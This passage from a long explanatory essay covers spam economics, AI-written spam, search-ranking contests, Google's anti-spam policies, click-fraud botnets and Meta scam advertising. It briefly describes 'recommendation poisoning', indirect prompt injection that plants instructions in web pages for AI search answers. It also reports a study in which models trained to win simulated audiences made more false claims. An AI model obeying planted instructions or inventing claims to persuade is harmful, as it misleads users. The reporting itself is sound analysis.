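The payment system offered another place to intervene. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Click Trajectories* that most measures against spam address only one part of the business, such as the emails or the websites. They bought products from the advertised sites and traced everything a spammer needs to turn a message into money, including web addresses, hosting, card payments and delivery of the goods.

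A single bank in Azerbaijan handled the payments for over 60% of the researchers' purchases. Spammers can replace a blocked web address cheaply and quickly, but finding another bank that will process cards for an illegal pharmacy is much harder. UC San Diego, where many of the researchers worked, said that, based on the findings, public policy in Western countries might be an effective way to intervene.

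Pressure on payments hurt some sellers. One person in the trade complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm" and that, in some sales programmes, sellers were lucky if half their payments went through. No filter had cut their income so directly. But the complaint does not show how far total spam fell, and the method works only where customers pay by card. Password thieves don't need a bank to accept card payments, and neither does someone who wants a forbidden answer from an AI system for personal use.

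Hundreds of independent senders can earn commissions from the same pharmacy and so depend on the same bank. The concentration of banks is therefore weak evidence for the rival hypothesis that a few organised operators do most of the damage.

Storm gives a rough idea of how much spam one large operator sends. If the researchers saw 1.5% of Storm, the pharmacy campaign sent about 900 million messages a day, or under 1% of the world's spam. Spamhaus's figures for professional gangs imply a similar average share. A few hundred operators can therefore send most of the world's spam without the total depending on any one of them.

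Specialists also infected computers and rented them to spammers. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, a study based on control servers of the Cutwail botnet, describes some of the largest spammers trading and exchanging ideas with each other. Email spam therefore comes both from professional businesses that compete, share suppliers and learn from one another, and from slower senders who use older tools. Closing one business leaves the rest running, but cutting off a shared supplier can affect all the businesses that use it at once.

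### Spam written by AI

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran et al., 2025) estimates what share of malicious emails AI now writes, based on hundreds of thousands that the security company Barracuda had detected. Nobody can be certain whether a language model wrote a given email, but almost none sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can be AI-written. The researchers therefore used those older emails to measure how often three AI detectors raised false alarms.

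By April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam, according to the study's most precise method. For business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier, the figure was at least 14%. Both figures are shares of the emails, so they do not show whether the total number rose.

Senders used AI mainly to polish their language and to produce several versions of the same message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers try different wordings to see which works best. Spammers had used software to vary their messages for decades, so AI made an existing step of the search easier. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were improving their emails rather than changing their strategies.

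The study cannot show whether AI helps spam get past filters, because it included only emails that Barracuda had caught. If AI-written spam got through more often than other spam, the sample would underrepresent it, and its true share of spam would be higher than 51%.

AI can also tailor each email to its recipient. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) found that emails based on automatic web searches about each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Criminals do not seem to have made much use of this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined a sample of 6,000 real phishing emails reported from September 2023 onwards. Only 8.6% of the targeted emails were personalised, against more than 90% of the AI-written emails the researchers produced for comparison.

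The economics of the Storm campaign suggest one reason. Suppose that personalising a message costs a hundredth of a cent, or $100 per million messages. Even if personalising tripled the pharmacy campaign's sales, it would bring in only about $24 per million messages, so the campaign would lose money. A fraudster who hopes to steal $10,000 from a company could easily afford to personalise messages at that price.

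Yet in April 2025 AI was much more common in ordinary spam than in business email compromise, where each success pays more. Bulk senders may have had more use for it, because filters that recognise copies force them to keep rewording their messages, while someone writing to a single company needs only one message.

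## Search-engine manipulation

An email spammer only has to get past the filter, but a website owner also has to outrank other websites. A search engine ranks pages by score, and a page far down the list gets few visitors even if it breaks no rule.

People learn more from a ranking than from a filter. If a page moves from 14th place to 9th after a change, its owner has reason to think the change helped, even if the page still earns nothing. The owner can also read every page that ranks higher, so successful examples are easy to find and copy.

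Unlike people in strategic classification, who stop adapting once they pass the threshold, competitors in a ranking have no stopping point. Suppose ten shops want the top place for "tents", and each spends a day every month adding phrases that the search engine seems to reward. If all ten do it equally well, the order stays the same and together they have spent ten days of work each month. A shop that skips the work falls to last place, even though its page is as good as before.

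Top search rankings are worth money partly because websites earn a commission when a reader follows an affiliate link and buys something. Fortune (2024) put the search engine optimization (SEO) industry, which works to make pages rank higher, at $76 billion in 2023.

### A ranking contest among students

On the open web, pages, competitors and ranking rules all change at once, so it is hard to tell how page owners respond to a ranking. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, therefore organised a contest in which 52 students wrote short texts for 31 search queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Each student competed on three queries, usually against four others, for eight rounds.

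After each round, the students saw the ranking and their competitors' texts and could revise their own. They never learned the ranking rule, which combined 25 measures of a text. Students who ranked high earned extra credit for the exam.

The lead changed often. Only two students never won a round, and nobody won more than 11 of a possible 24. The researchers examined texts that had lost at least four times in a row before winning. On measures such as the share of query words they contained, these texts gradually became more like the recent winners, whether they had started too high or too low. The students didn't know what the rule measured, but they changed the right features by imitating winners.

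Imitation also makes sense in theory. Suppose a text's score rises with the number of times it repeats the search words, up to some ideal number, and falls after that. If a text with two repetitions loses to one with six, the ideal must be more than two, or the first text would have won. The losing writer should therefore add repetitions, which makes the text more like the winner. Raifer and colleagues proved that a strategy of this kind minimises each writer's worst-case regret, meaning the most a writer could lose by not knowing the ranking rule. The real rule was more complicated, but the students behaved as if it had this shape.

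The imitation was regular enough to predict. When the lead changed hands, a program given only how each text had changed and how similar it was to the last winner correctly labelled 87.8% of texts as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for labelling every text a loser.

Five paid readers judged each text, and the share of texts they found relevant to the query generally fell over the eight rounds. Keyword stuffing, the unnatural repetition of search words, declined until the fifth round and then increased. The organisers had raised the rewards for high rankings in that round, which may explain the increase. The penalty for stuffing was mild. If at least four readers marked a text as stuffed, it swapped places with the next one down half the time.

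The organisers also caused some of the decline. From the second round, they rewarded texts for differing from a relevant example that every student had received at the start, and students responded by adding irrelevant material. The contest is therefore good evidence that people imitate winners, but weaker evidence that competition alone makes content worse.

Later work treats this behaviour as something a search engine should plan for. Ben-Basat et al. (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that when page authors adapt, always ranking the most relevant pages first can serve users worse than a ranking with some randomness. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, studied how a search engine could use page authors' tendency to copy one another to get more of the content it wants. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) extended the game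 to authors who want one page to rank well for several queries.

### Language models trained to win an audience

Researchers can now run such contests without students. *CSP* (2025) describes a simulator in which each player revises a text, sees the new ranking and the competing texts, and revises again.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, went further and trained language models on the results of competition. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks, which were selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about news stories. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict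 the customers' comments. The other two tasks worked the same way, with voters or social media users as the audience.

They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
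|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The trained models also used more populist language in campaign messages and encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often on social media.

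The paper's headline figures make the increases look larger than they are. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version that produced the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

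Two of the cases don't fit a simple trade-off between success and honesty. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more successful, so some of the increase in false claims may come from the training process rather than from what customers wanted.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the model had become more persuasive to humans, at least in sales. However, the simulated customers never received a product, so they couldn't complain or return it, and inventing a feature carried no penalty. A real seller who depends on repeat customers has more reason to be accurate than one who earns a commission from strangers.

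### Optimization, specification gaps and deception

Most attempts to rank higher are legitimate. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO. For example, a clinic that puts its opening hours under a clear heading helps both search engines and patients.

A website exploits a specification gap when it publishes hundreds of lists of "best" products that nobody there has tested. The pages could rank well and every sentence could be true, but they would be of little use to readers.

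Outright deception involves a lie or an intrusion. A manipulator may show the search engine one page and visitors another, which is called cloaking, or break into someone else's website.

Sites can be hard to classify. Two of the researchers in the study by Bevendorff and colleagues independently sorted the most common sites in their results into classes such as magazines, "review farms" and spam, and agreed on 76%. Most disagreements they describe were over whether a site was a review farm or something else, either a magazine or spam. A classifier trained on such labels would learn from some decisions that even specialists dispute.

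### A year of product searches

Bevendorff and colleagues ran 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, and saved the top 20 results from each. They started in August 2022 and repeated the searches about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the study effectively compares two large search engines.

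Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of Startpage's results, 42% of Bing's and 41% of DuckDuckGo's, but only 2.35% of a large archive of popular web pages. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract about a majority of all search results. The archive is also a poor comparison, because someone searching for the best headphones is more likely than the average web reader to want a page that links to shops. For the same queries on the archive, 18% of the results from ChatNoir, a simple research search engine, were affiliate pages. SEO may explain part of the gap between ChatNoir and the commercial engines, since site owners design their pages for Google and Bing, not ChatNoir. The gap may also exist because the archive contains fewer reviews.

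On average, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text. The correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, nearly a perfect straight line. But the researchers calculated it from averages over huge numbers of pages at each position, so individual pages could still differ greatly. They found that affiliate links could not predict a given page's rank, and they do not suggest that adding links would raise it.

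The study also measured quality indirectly. It assessed how varied a page's vocabulary was and how easy the text was to read, but not whether the advice was sound. Simple, repetitive text may suit someone comparing ten kettles. The study is better evidence that high-ranking review pages are more commercial and more alike than that their recommendations are worse.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often disappeared immediately or within two weeks after one of these updates. The 95th percentile of affiliate links per page in Google's results dropped sharply after September 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023, but it rose slowly again between updates.

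One would expect this pattern if other actors take over when a large operator disappears. But the study tracked websites, not their owners, so the same people may have returned under new names. Some sites began as apparently genuine review pages and later switched to mass-produced lists. Others had probably changed owners or been hacked, much as buyers took over YouTube channels for their existing audiences.

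Bing improved more than Google, though from a worse starting point. The number of the most link-heavy pages in its results fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The researchers could not tell whether Bing had acted against these pages or had benefited when Google's updates caused some of them to shut down. The vocabulary of the results became less varied on all the search engines, so the text may have kept getting worse even as the worst affiliate spam declined.

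404 Media's headline, *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*, overstates the study's results. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that Google's results had improved somewhat in terms of affiliate spam during their year of measurements. They had no measurements from before August 2022, so they could not test many users' belief that search had been better in earlier years.

### One campaign from the inside

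The product study covered only the results that reached users. For *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) infiltrated GR, a botnet that produced such results. Unlike Storm, which ran on infected home computers, GR consisted of hacked websites. Its operator filled pages on these sites with popular search terms and used cloaking to hide the pages from ordinary visitors. The operator sent people who arrived from a search engine to scams such as fake antivirus programs.

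GR was modest in size, and the set of websites it used changed slowly, whereas email botnets constantly lose machines and have to replace them. The researchers took this as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on GR. Its main innovations followed changes in the scams that paid for it. A manipulator may therefore keep using methods that still work for a long time and put more effort into finding better income.

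GR was a coordinated business, which supports the hypothesis that organised operators do much of the damage. But there can be many such businesses. *Search + Seizure*, a later study of counterfeit luxury goods by Wang, Der and colleagues, identified 52 separate campaigns in eight months of data, so a search engine that shut down the largest would still have faced 51 others in that market alone.

### Google's rules on mass production and borrowed reputation

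Google's older rule against mass-produced pages covered automatically generated text. In March 2024, the company replaced it with a rule on "scaled content abuse", which covers large numbers of unoriginal pages made mainly to manipulate rankings. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it no longer matters whether people, software or both produced the pages. It had become hard to tell how a page was made, and a rule that depended on this left a gap for anyone who mixed human and automated work.

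A second new rule covered expired domains, which are web addresses whose owners have let them lapse. Someone might buy the old address of a medical site and fill it with casino pages, hoping that the old site's reputation will help them rank in search results. Using an old address for a new and useful site remains acceptable.

The third rule concerned websites that rent out their reputation. A trusted educational site might host another company's reviews of payday loans, which then rank higher than they would on that company's own site. Google called this "site reputation abuse", and critics call it "parasite SEO". The rule took effect on 5 May 2024 and applied to outside material published with little or no oversight by the host. A newspaper closely involved in producing its coupon pages could keep them in the search results.

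That exception rewarded the host's involvement whether or not it improved the page. Over the following months, Google reviewed arrangements that included licensing deals and partial ownership. In November, about six and a half months after the rule took effect, Google closed the gap by announcing in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that "no amount of first-party involvement" would excuse using a host's reputation in this way. Google did not say how many of these arrangements predated the rule, so it is unclear how far companies had redesigned their business to fit the exception.

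Google also warned site owners that moving the offending pages to another established site would solve the problem for the first host but could create the same violation at the second.

According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025), Google began penalising sites in the United States in May 2024 but did not appear to reach Italy, Spain and other European countries until January 2025. A host there could therefore have profited for about eight months longer than an American one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) quotes a German specialist who found that, after penalties arrived, a search for coupon codes that had previously listed many news websites no longer had third-party content at the top. This is a single search, but it suggests that penalties work quickly against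 pages that Google has identified.

Google's published figures contradict the claim that its search results are getting worse. Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reports that the March 2024 changes and earlier work since 2022 reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, more than the 40% the company had expected. The figure comes from Google's own evaluations, and the announcement doesn't give the starting level. A 45% reduction would leave 11% of results low-quality if the starting level was 20%, but only 1.1% if it was 2%. The figure also doesn't show whether results had become worse before 2022.

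### The European Commission's objection

Publishers complained that the site reputation policy cost them income. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into the policy under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest online platforms to treat businesses fairly. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites" (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*, 2025). Google called the investigation "misguided" and "without merit", according to The Current.

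A newspaper's coupon section, run by an outside company, may save readers money and help pay for journalism. It may also outrank a better coupon site only because the newspaper is well known, so both sides could describe the same page accurately. Google's rule depends on whether the publisher is trying to exploit its reputation, and a purpose is harder to observe than a false claim or a hidden page. In the Commission's view, the penalties fell on legitimate businesses, which would make those penalties false positives.

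Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) made a concession in Europe. It says that from 30 August 2026, penalties Google's staff impose under the policy no longer affect people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Elsewhere, the penalties still apply to the offending part of a site. Google said it was still concerned that applying the EU's Digital Markets Act too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

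Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reported that the Commission welcomed the "repeal" of the policy and would monitor what replaced it. Breaches of the DMA can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. "Repeal" overstates the change, because Google may still separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time it has to rank on its own merits. This could remove much of the benefit of borrowing the site's reputation without a formal penalty.

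Google also rewrote its guidance, replacing the earlier examples with four factors it uses to identify abuse, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse (Parasite SEO) Policy*. This gives more information about Google's reasoning both to publishers and to companies looking for an arrangement that narrowly avoids a penalty.

### Manipulating AI-written answers

Google now also answers many searches with AI-written text, in features called AI Overviews and AI Mode. Companies may want these answers to recommend their products, and an industry called generative engine optimization (GEO) has grown up to help them. As with ordinary SEO, some of this work is harmless. For example, a manufacturer that publishes clear and accurate specifications helps AI systems describe its product correctly.

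Some methods are less innocent, such as the biased lists of "best" products described in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google ai search spam policy* (2026). These lists are written so that AI systems will treat them as reliable and repeat their recommendations. Another method, "recommendation poisoning", tries to take control of the system by planting instructions to remember a particular website as an authority. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, the attack that contest entrants used against AI agents.

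Earlier in 2026, a BBC journalist used tricks of this kind to get Google's AI results to rank him as the best "hot dog eating tech journalist". The test showed that one person could get a made-up title into an AI answer. But nobody else wanted that title, so no other pages competed with his or contradicted them. Getting an AI system to recommend a particular brand of headphones should be much harder, because hundreds of businesses want the same recommendation and many independent reviews already exist.

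On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-written answers, and its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate them. PPC Land (2026) points out that this applied existing rules rather than adding new ones. Offenders can fall in the ordinary rankings or disappear from them, which matters to a shop that depends on search traffic but much less to someone who can put the same biased list on a new website the next day.

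## Fake clicks, fake streams and scam advertisements

A search manipulator still needs real people to visit a page. Someone who sells advertising space can sometimes make money without real visitors, because advertisers pay for clicks and views that a machine can imitate. Fake music streams work the same way. With scam advertisements, the fraudster is the advertiser, who pays the platform like any other customer and steals from the people who respond.

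### How a click or a stream becomes money

When someone clicks on a search advertisement, the advertiser pays the search engine. If the advertisement appeared on another company's website, the search engine typically keeps 30% of the price and pays the rest to that company, the publisher. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) describes how publishers pass advertisements on to smaller publishers, who may pass them on again. Each company takes a cut, and the search engine often never learns who the last publisher is. The researchers found chains that ran through as many as 13 web domains.

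A publisher who gets machines to click on advertisements collects a share of the advertiser's payment each time. A well-known newspaper would risk its reputation and advertising income by doing this, but an unknown website has little to lose, and its owner may be able to rejoin the network through another middleman. Some advertisers pay for each view instead of each click, so a fraudster can earn money just by loading pages that nobody sees.

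Many music services pool their income and divide most of it among rights holders according to their share of streams. If a pool of $1 million covers 200 million streams, each stream earns half a cent. A fraudster who adds a million fake streams takes about $5,000, which comes out of other musicians' payments.

Fraud classifiers try to tell whether a click, view or stream came from an interested person. Some look for infected computers, and others for publishers with unusual traffic. Advertising networks can also check what share of clicks lead to a sale. Suppose a publisher sends 100 real visitors, ten of whom buy something, and then adds 100 fake clicks. The share of its clicks that lead to a sale falls from 10% to 5%, so the network halves the price it pays per click, and the publisher earns the same amount as before.

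This method, called smart-pricing, works without identifying any fake clicks. In practice it is less exact because auction prices keep changing and publishers differ in other ways.

### Three organised operations

ZeroAccess was a botnet that first earned money from fake antivirus software and turned to click fraud in 2011. By August 2013 it controlled an estimated 1.9 million computers. One of its programs clicked on advertisements in a hidden window. Another sent real people to advertisers' sites when they clicked on ordinary search results, which was much harder to detect because some of those people might buy something.

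Pearce and colleagues found that the publishers and middlemen who relied on ZeroAccess had conversion rates (sales or similar results per click) as low as a third of those in a random sample. Smart-pricing reduced their payments, but advertisers still paid 10 to 30 cents for each discounted click.

On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed the fraud. The operators sent out new software within hours, and some of the clicking resumed. The next day they stopped it all with an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG". Three months later they started again, with automatic clicking only.

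US prosecutors later charged eight people from Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan over two other operations, Methbot and 3ve. Methbot posed as an advertising network and loaded advertisements on more than 5,000 fake websites, according to CyberScoop. Its operators used computers rented from commercial data centres, according to the indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018). 3ve used hidden browsers on infected home and business computers. Security Boulevard (2018) lists the losses from each operation.

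| Operation | Period | Computers | Cost to advertisers and other businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess | Measured in late 2013 | About 1.9 million infected | Roughly $100,000 a day (estimate) |
| Methbot | September 2014 to December 2016 | 1,900 servers | $7 million in total |
| 3ve | December 2015 to October 2018 | 1.7 million infected | $29 million in total |

The court figures average about $8,000 a day for Methbot and $28,000 a day for 3ve. Much of the money reached the people in charge. The U.S. Department of Justice recovered over $15 million of 3ve's proceeds from Swiss bank accounts, about half of the losses. The scheme's leader was to forfeit more than $8 million of the money in Swiss accounts, according to the department's *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*. A court sentenced Aleksandr Zhukov of Methbot to ten years in prison and ordered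 him to pay $3,827,493, the department reported.

These cases are evidence against the view that fraud is purely uncoordinated. Small groups wrote the software, ran the servers and could change or stop the whole operation at once. 3ve's operators also monitored whether security companies had flagged particular computers as fraudulent, which uncoordinated actors would have had to learn from lost income.

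The market for the clicks was less centralised. Pearce and colleagues suspected many publishers of complicity, since everyone in the chain earns from a fake click. A middleman who doesn't ask where the clicks come from can profit without any agreement with the botnet's owners. A small group could therefore produce the clicks while many companies sold them on, acting on similar incentives but without a common plan. The long chains of middlemen also hide who gets paid, so the money is probably harder to cut off than it was for spam-advertised pharmacies, which relied on a few banks.

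### Scam advertisements from many small advertisers

Scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram looks more like the work of many uncoordinated actors. In late 2025, Reuters published a series of articles based on internal documents from Meta, which owns both services. The articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year, or a little over a tenth of a cent per view.

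Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said the true figure was lower because the estimate included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give an updated figure. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta believed that about a quarter of its advertisements for scams and banned products came from China, usually from small and medium-sized businesses. It sold advertising there through 11 large agencies, which supplied smaller agencies whose clients changed constantly. Meta often didn't know who those clients were.

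Bans are a weak deterrent in this market because a new account costs so little. A Reuters reporter told three small agencies that he wanted to run banned advertisements, and each set up an account for $30 or less. His advertisements, which promised returns of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen enquiries. He told those who responded that the advertisements were a test.

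Meta's software also offered to write ten variants of his advertisement, test them on users and spend his money on those that performed best. He declined, but an advertiser who accepts no longer has to search for a persuasive message, because the platform does it automatically.

Some operators were large. Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns in 2025 that had together brought in $67 million a month. This is about 11.5% of the monthly income implied by the $7 billion estimate, so most of the money came from elsewhere.

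A crackdown in China roughly tests the rival hypothesis that a few organised operators cause most of the damage. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta reduced banned advertising from 19% to 9% of the company's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and for a time let new agencies in again. By mid-2025 a new group of agencies had arrived, and the share had risen to 16%. The rebound fits a population that newcomers can easily join, but enforcement had also weakened, so it doesn't show that newcomers would have replaced the banned advertisers under continued pressure.

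### How a high threshold leaves room for fraud

According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would remove about 900 fraudsters and 100 honest businesses. Under the 95% threshold, all 1,000 would stay. That threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters in place.

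As in strategic classification, fraudsters only need to stay below the threshold, so they can keep earning at a score of 94%. According to the documents, small advertisers could also collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked them, and some large spenders could collect more than 500.

An advertising platform earns money from the scams it lets through, which gives it a conflict of interest that an email provider doesn't have. A platform could choose a 95% threshold either to spare honest customers or to keep the income, so the threshold alone doesn't reveal the motive. The documents offer more direct evidence. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisements also counted toward that amount.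 If 10.1% of revenue came from banned advertising, the team could have removed at most about $1 of every $67 that such advertising brought in. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta charged suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold more for advertisements. This can make some scams unprofitable, but it works best against those with thin profit margins. Suppose a scam that supplies no product brings in $3 for every $1 of advertising, while an honest shop brings in $1.20 after paying for its goods. If the classifier flags both as suspicious and the platform charges them 50% more for advertising, the scam still makes a large profit, but the shop loses money. In Meta's tests, scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly after the change, so the surcharge deterred some fraud.

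A lower threshold would not have solved the whole problem, because Meta's rules did not cover many scams (a specification gap). When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and implausible discounts, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### Checking who the advertisers are

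Identity checks make a banned account harder to replace. Taiwan required Meta to verify all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, and Meta complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's government reported much larger falls over a year, including 96% for investment scams, but it had also introduced its own scanning system and a way for citizens to report scams.

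Some of the fraud moved to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries, and when Meta blocked their advertisements in Taiwan, its system showed those advertisements more often elsewhere. Taiwan's figures therefore overstate the worldwide benefit.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Documents from 2024 describe a policy of accepting universal verification only where the law required it. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation and said that verification was "not a silver bullet". He said 70% of revenue already came from advertisers whom Meta considered verified.

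In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements, after a similar suit by a California county, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. The state alleges that Meta knew about the scams and kept profiting from them.

Private plaintiffs may find it harder to win. In August, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing one suit "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. In another case, Meta argued that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, as MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reported. No filter could block all misleading content, but Rhode Island's complaint is about scams Meta allegedly knew of and could have reduced.

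On 3 December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says Meta failed to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically, and suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue, the maximum fine would be almost $10 billion, more than the estimated yearly income from the riskiest scam advertisements.

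Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to the Associated Press's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The removals can't be compared with the earlier estimate of 15 billion a day, because that estimate counts views and one advertisement can have thousands of them.

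### AI-made music and fake listeners

Deezer, a music streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days, these tracks made up more than half of all uploads. But they accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent.

If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of these are fake, genuine listening to AI tracks is about 0.3% of all streams. This is rough because "up to 85%" is a maximum and comes from an earlier year. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the low share doesn't show how popular they would be if Deezer treated them like other music.

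AI makes songs cheap to produce and replace, but fraudsters still have to generate the streams. The large number of uploads is therefore weak evidence of how much money fraudsters make or how many of them there are. The fraud figure also covers only streams that Deezer detected as fake, and detection may have prevented some of the payments.

### How far to trust the totals

A company's fraud detector records only the fraud it catches, so its records alone can't show the total. Ten million detected fake clicks would mean a total of about 11 million if the detector catches 90% of fake clicks, but 100 million if it catches 10%.

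An independent source can reveal how many infected computers a list misses. Pearce and colleagues checked a list of computers in the ZeroAccess botnet against signals that infected computers had sent to web addresses the researchers controlled. The list contained only 200,708 of the 336,609 small groups of internet addresses that appeared in the signals, so it had missed about 40% of them.

The seizure of ZeroAccess's servers gave the researchers another way to check which clicks depended on the botnet, because those clicks should have stopped at that moment. Some honest traffic also stopped then, for example because an advertiser's budget had run out. The researchers examined about 2,000 suspicious traffic sellers by hand and confidently linked only 54 to the botnet.

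Those 54 produced over 100,000 clicks a day. The researchers doubled this to allow for fraud they had missed at the same advertising network, then multiplied by five for other networks. The resulting million clicks would cost advertisers $100,000 a day at 10 cents a click, or $300,000 at 30 cents. They called their figure a "best guess" and could not tell how much the botnet's owners received. eWeek quotes one of the researchers, Vern Paxson, on how hard it is to reach "a sound estimate of financial scale".

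Estimates for the whole industry are even less certain. BuzzFeed News put advertising fraud at $19 billion for 2018, in an article that also quoted an executive at White Ops, a company that sells fraud detection. 3ve cost businesses about $10 million a year, so that total would equal roughly 1,900 operations of its size. Prosecutors may have found only a tiny part of the problem, or the estimate may be much too high. Companies that sell detection benefit when customers think fraud is common, while advertising platforms benefit when customers think it is rare.

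Meta's internal estimates are more useful than most because the company made them for its own planning and they were unflattering. Meta can more easily influence its public record. Reuters reported that Japanese regulators judged Meta's progress by searching its public library of advertisements for scams. Meta's staff worked out which searches people used, ran them repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Stone said this was not misleading because the deleted advertisements also disappeared from Meta's services. But the staff had removed the scams those searches could find, so clean results were no longer good evidence about the remaining advertisements.

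## Children's videos on YouTube, from Elsagate to AI-made channels

Scam advertisers have to buy their audience, but YouTube recommends videos automatically, so anyone who uploads one may get an audience for free. YouTube also shares advertising income with uploaders who belong to its partner programme. Toddlers are a valuable audience because they will watch many versions of the same song and often can't tell an imitation from the real cartoon. In 2016 and 2017, uploaders published large numbers of videos showing familiar children's characters in violent, frightening or sexual scenes. People called this Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*.

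### Costumes, cartoons and keywords

The channel Webs & Tiaras started in March 2016. In its videos, adults dressed as Spider-Man, Elsa and other characters acted out bizarre scenes without speaking, so children in any country could follow them. Within about a year the channel had 4 billion views and was gaining more than 100 million a week, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube’s Latest Bizarre Trend Has Adults Dressing Up*. Many similar channels appeared. Some of their sketches were harmless slapstick, while others involved injections, pregnancy or toilet humour.

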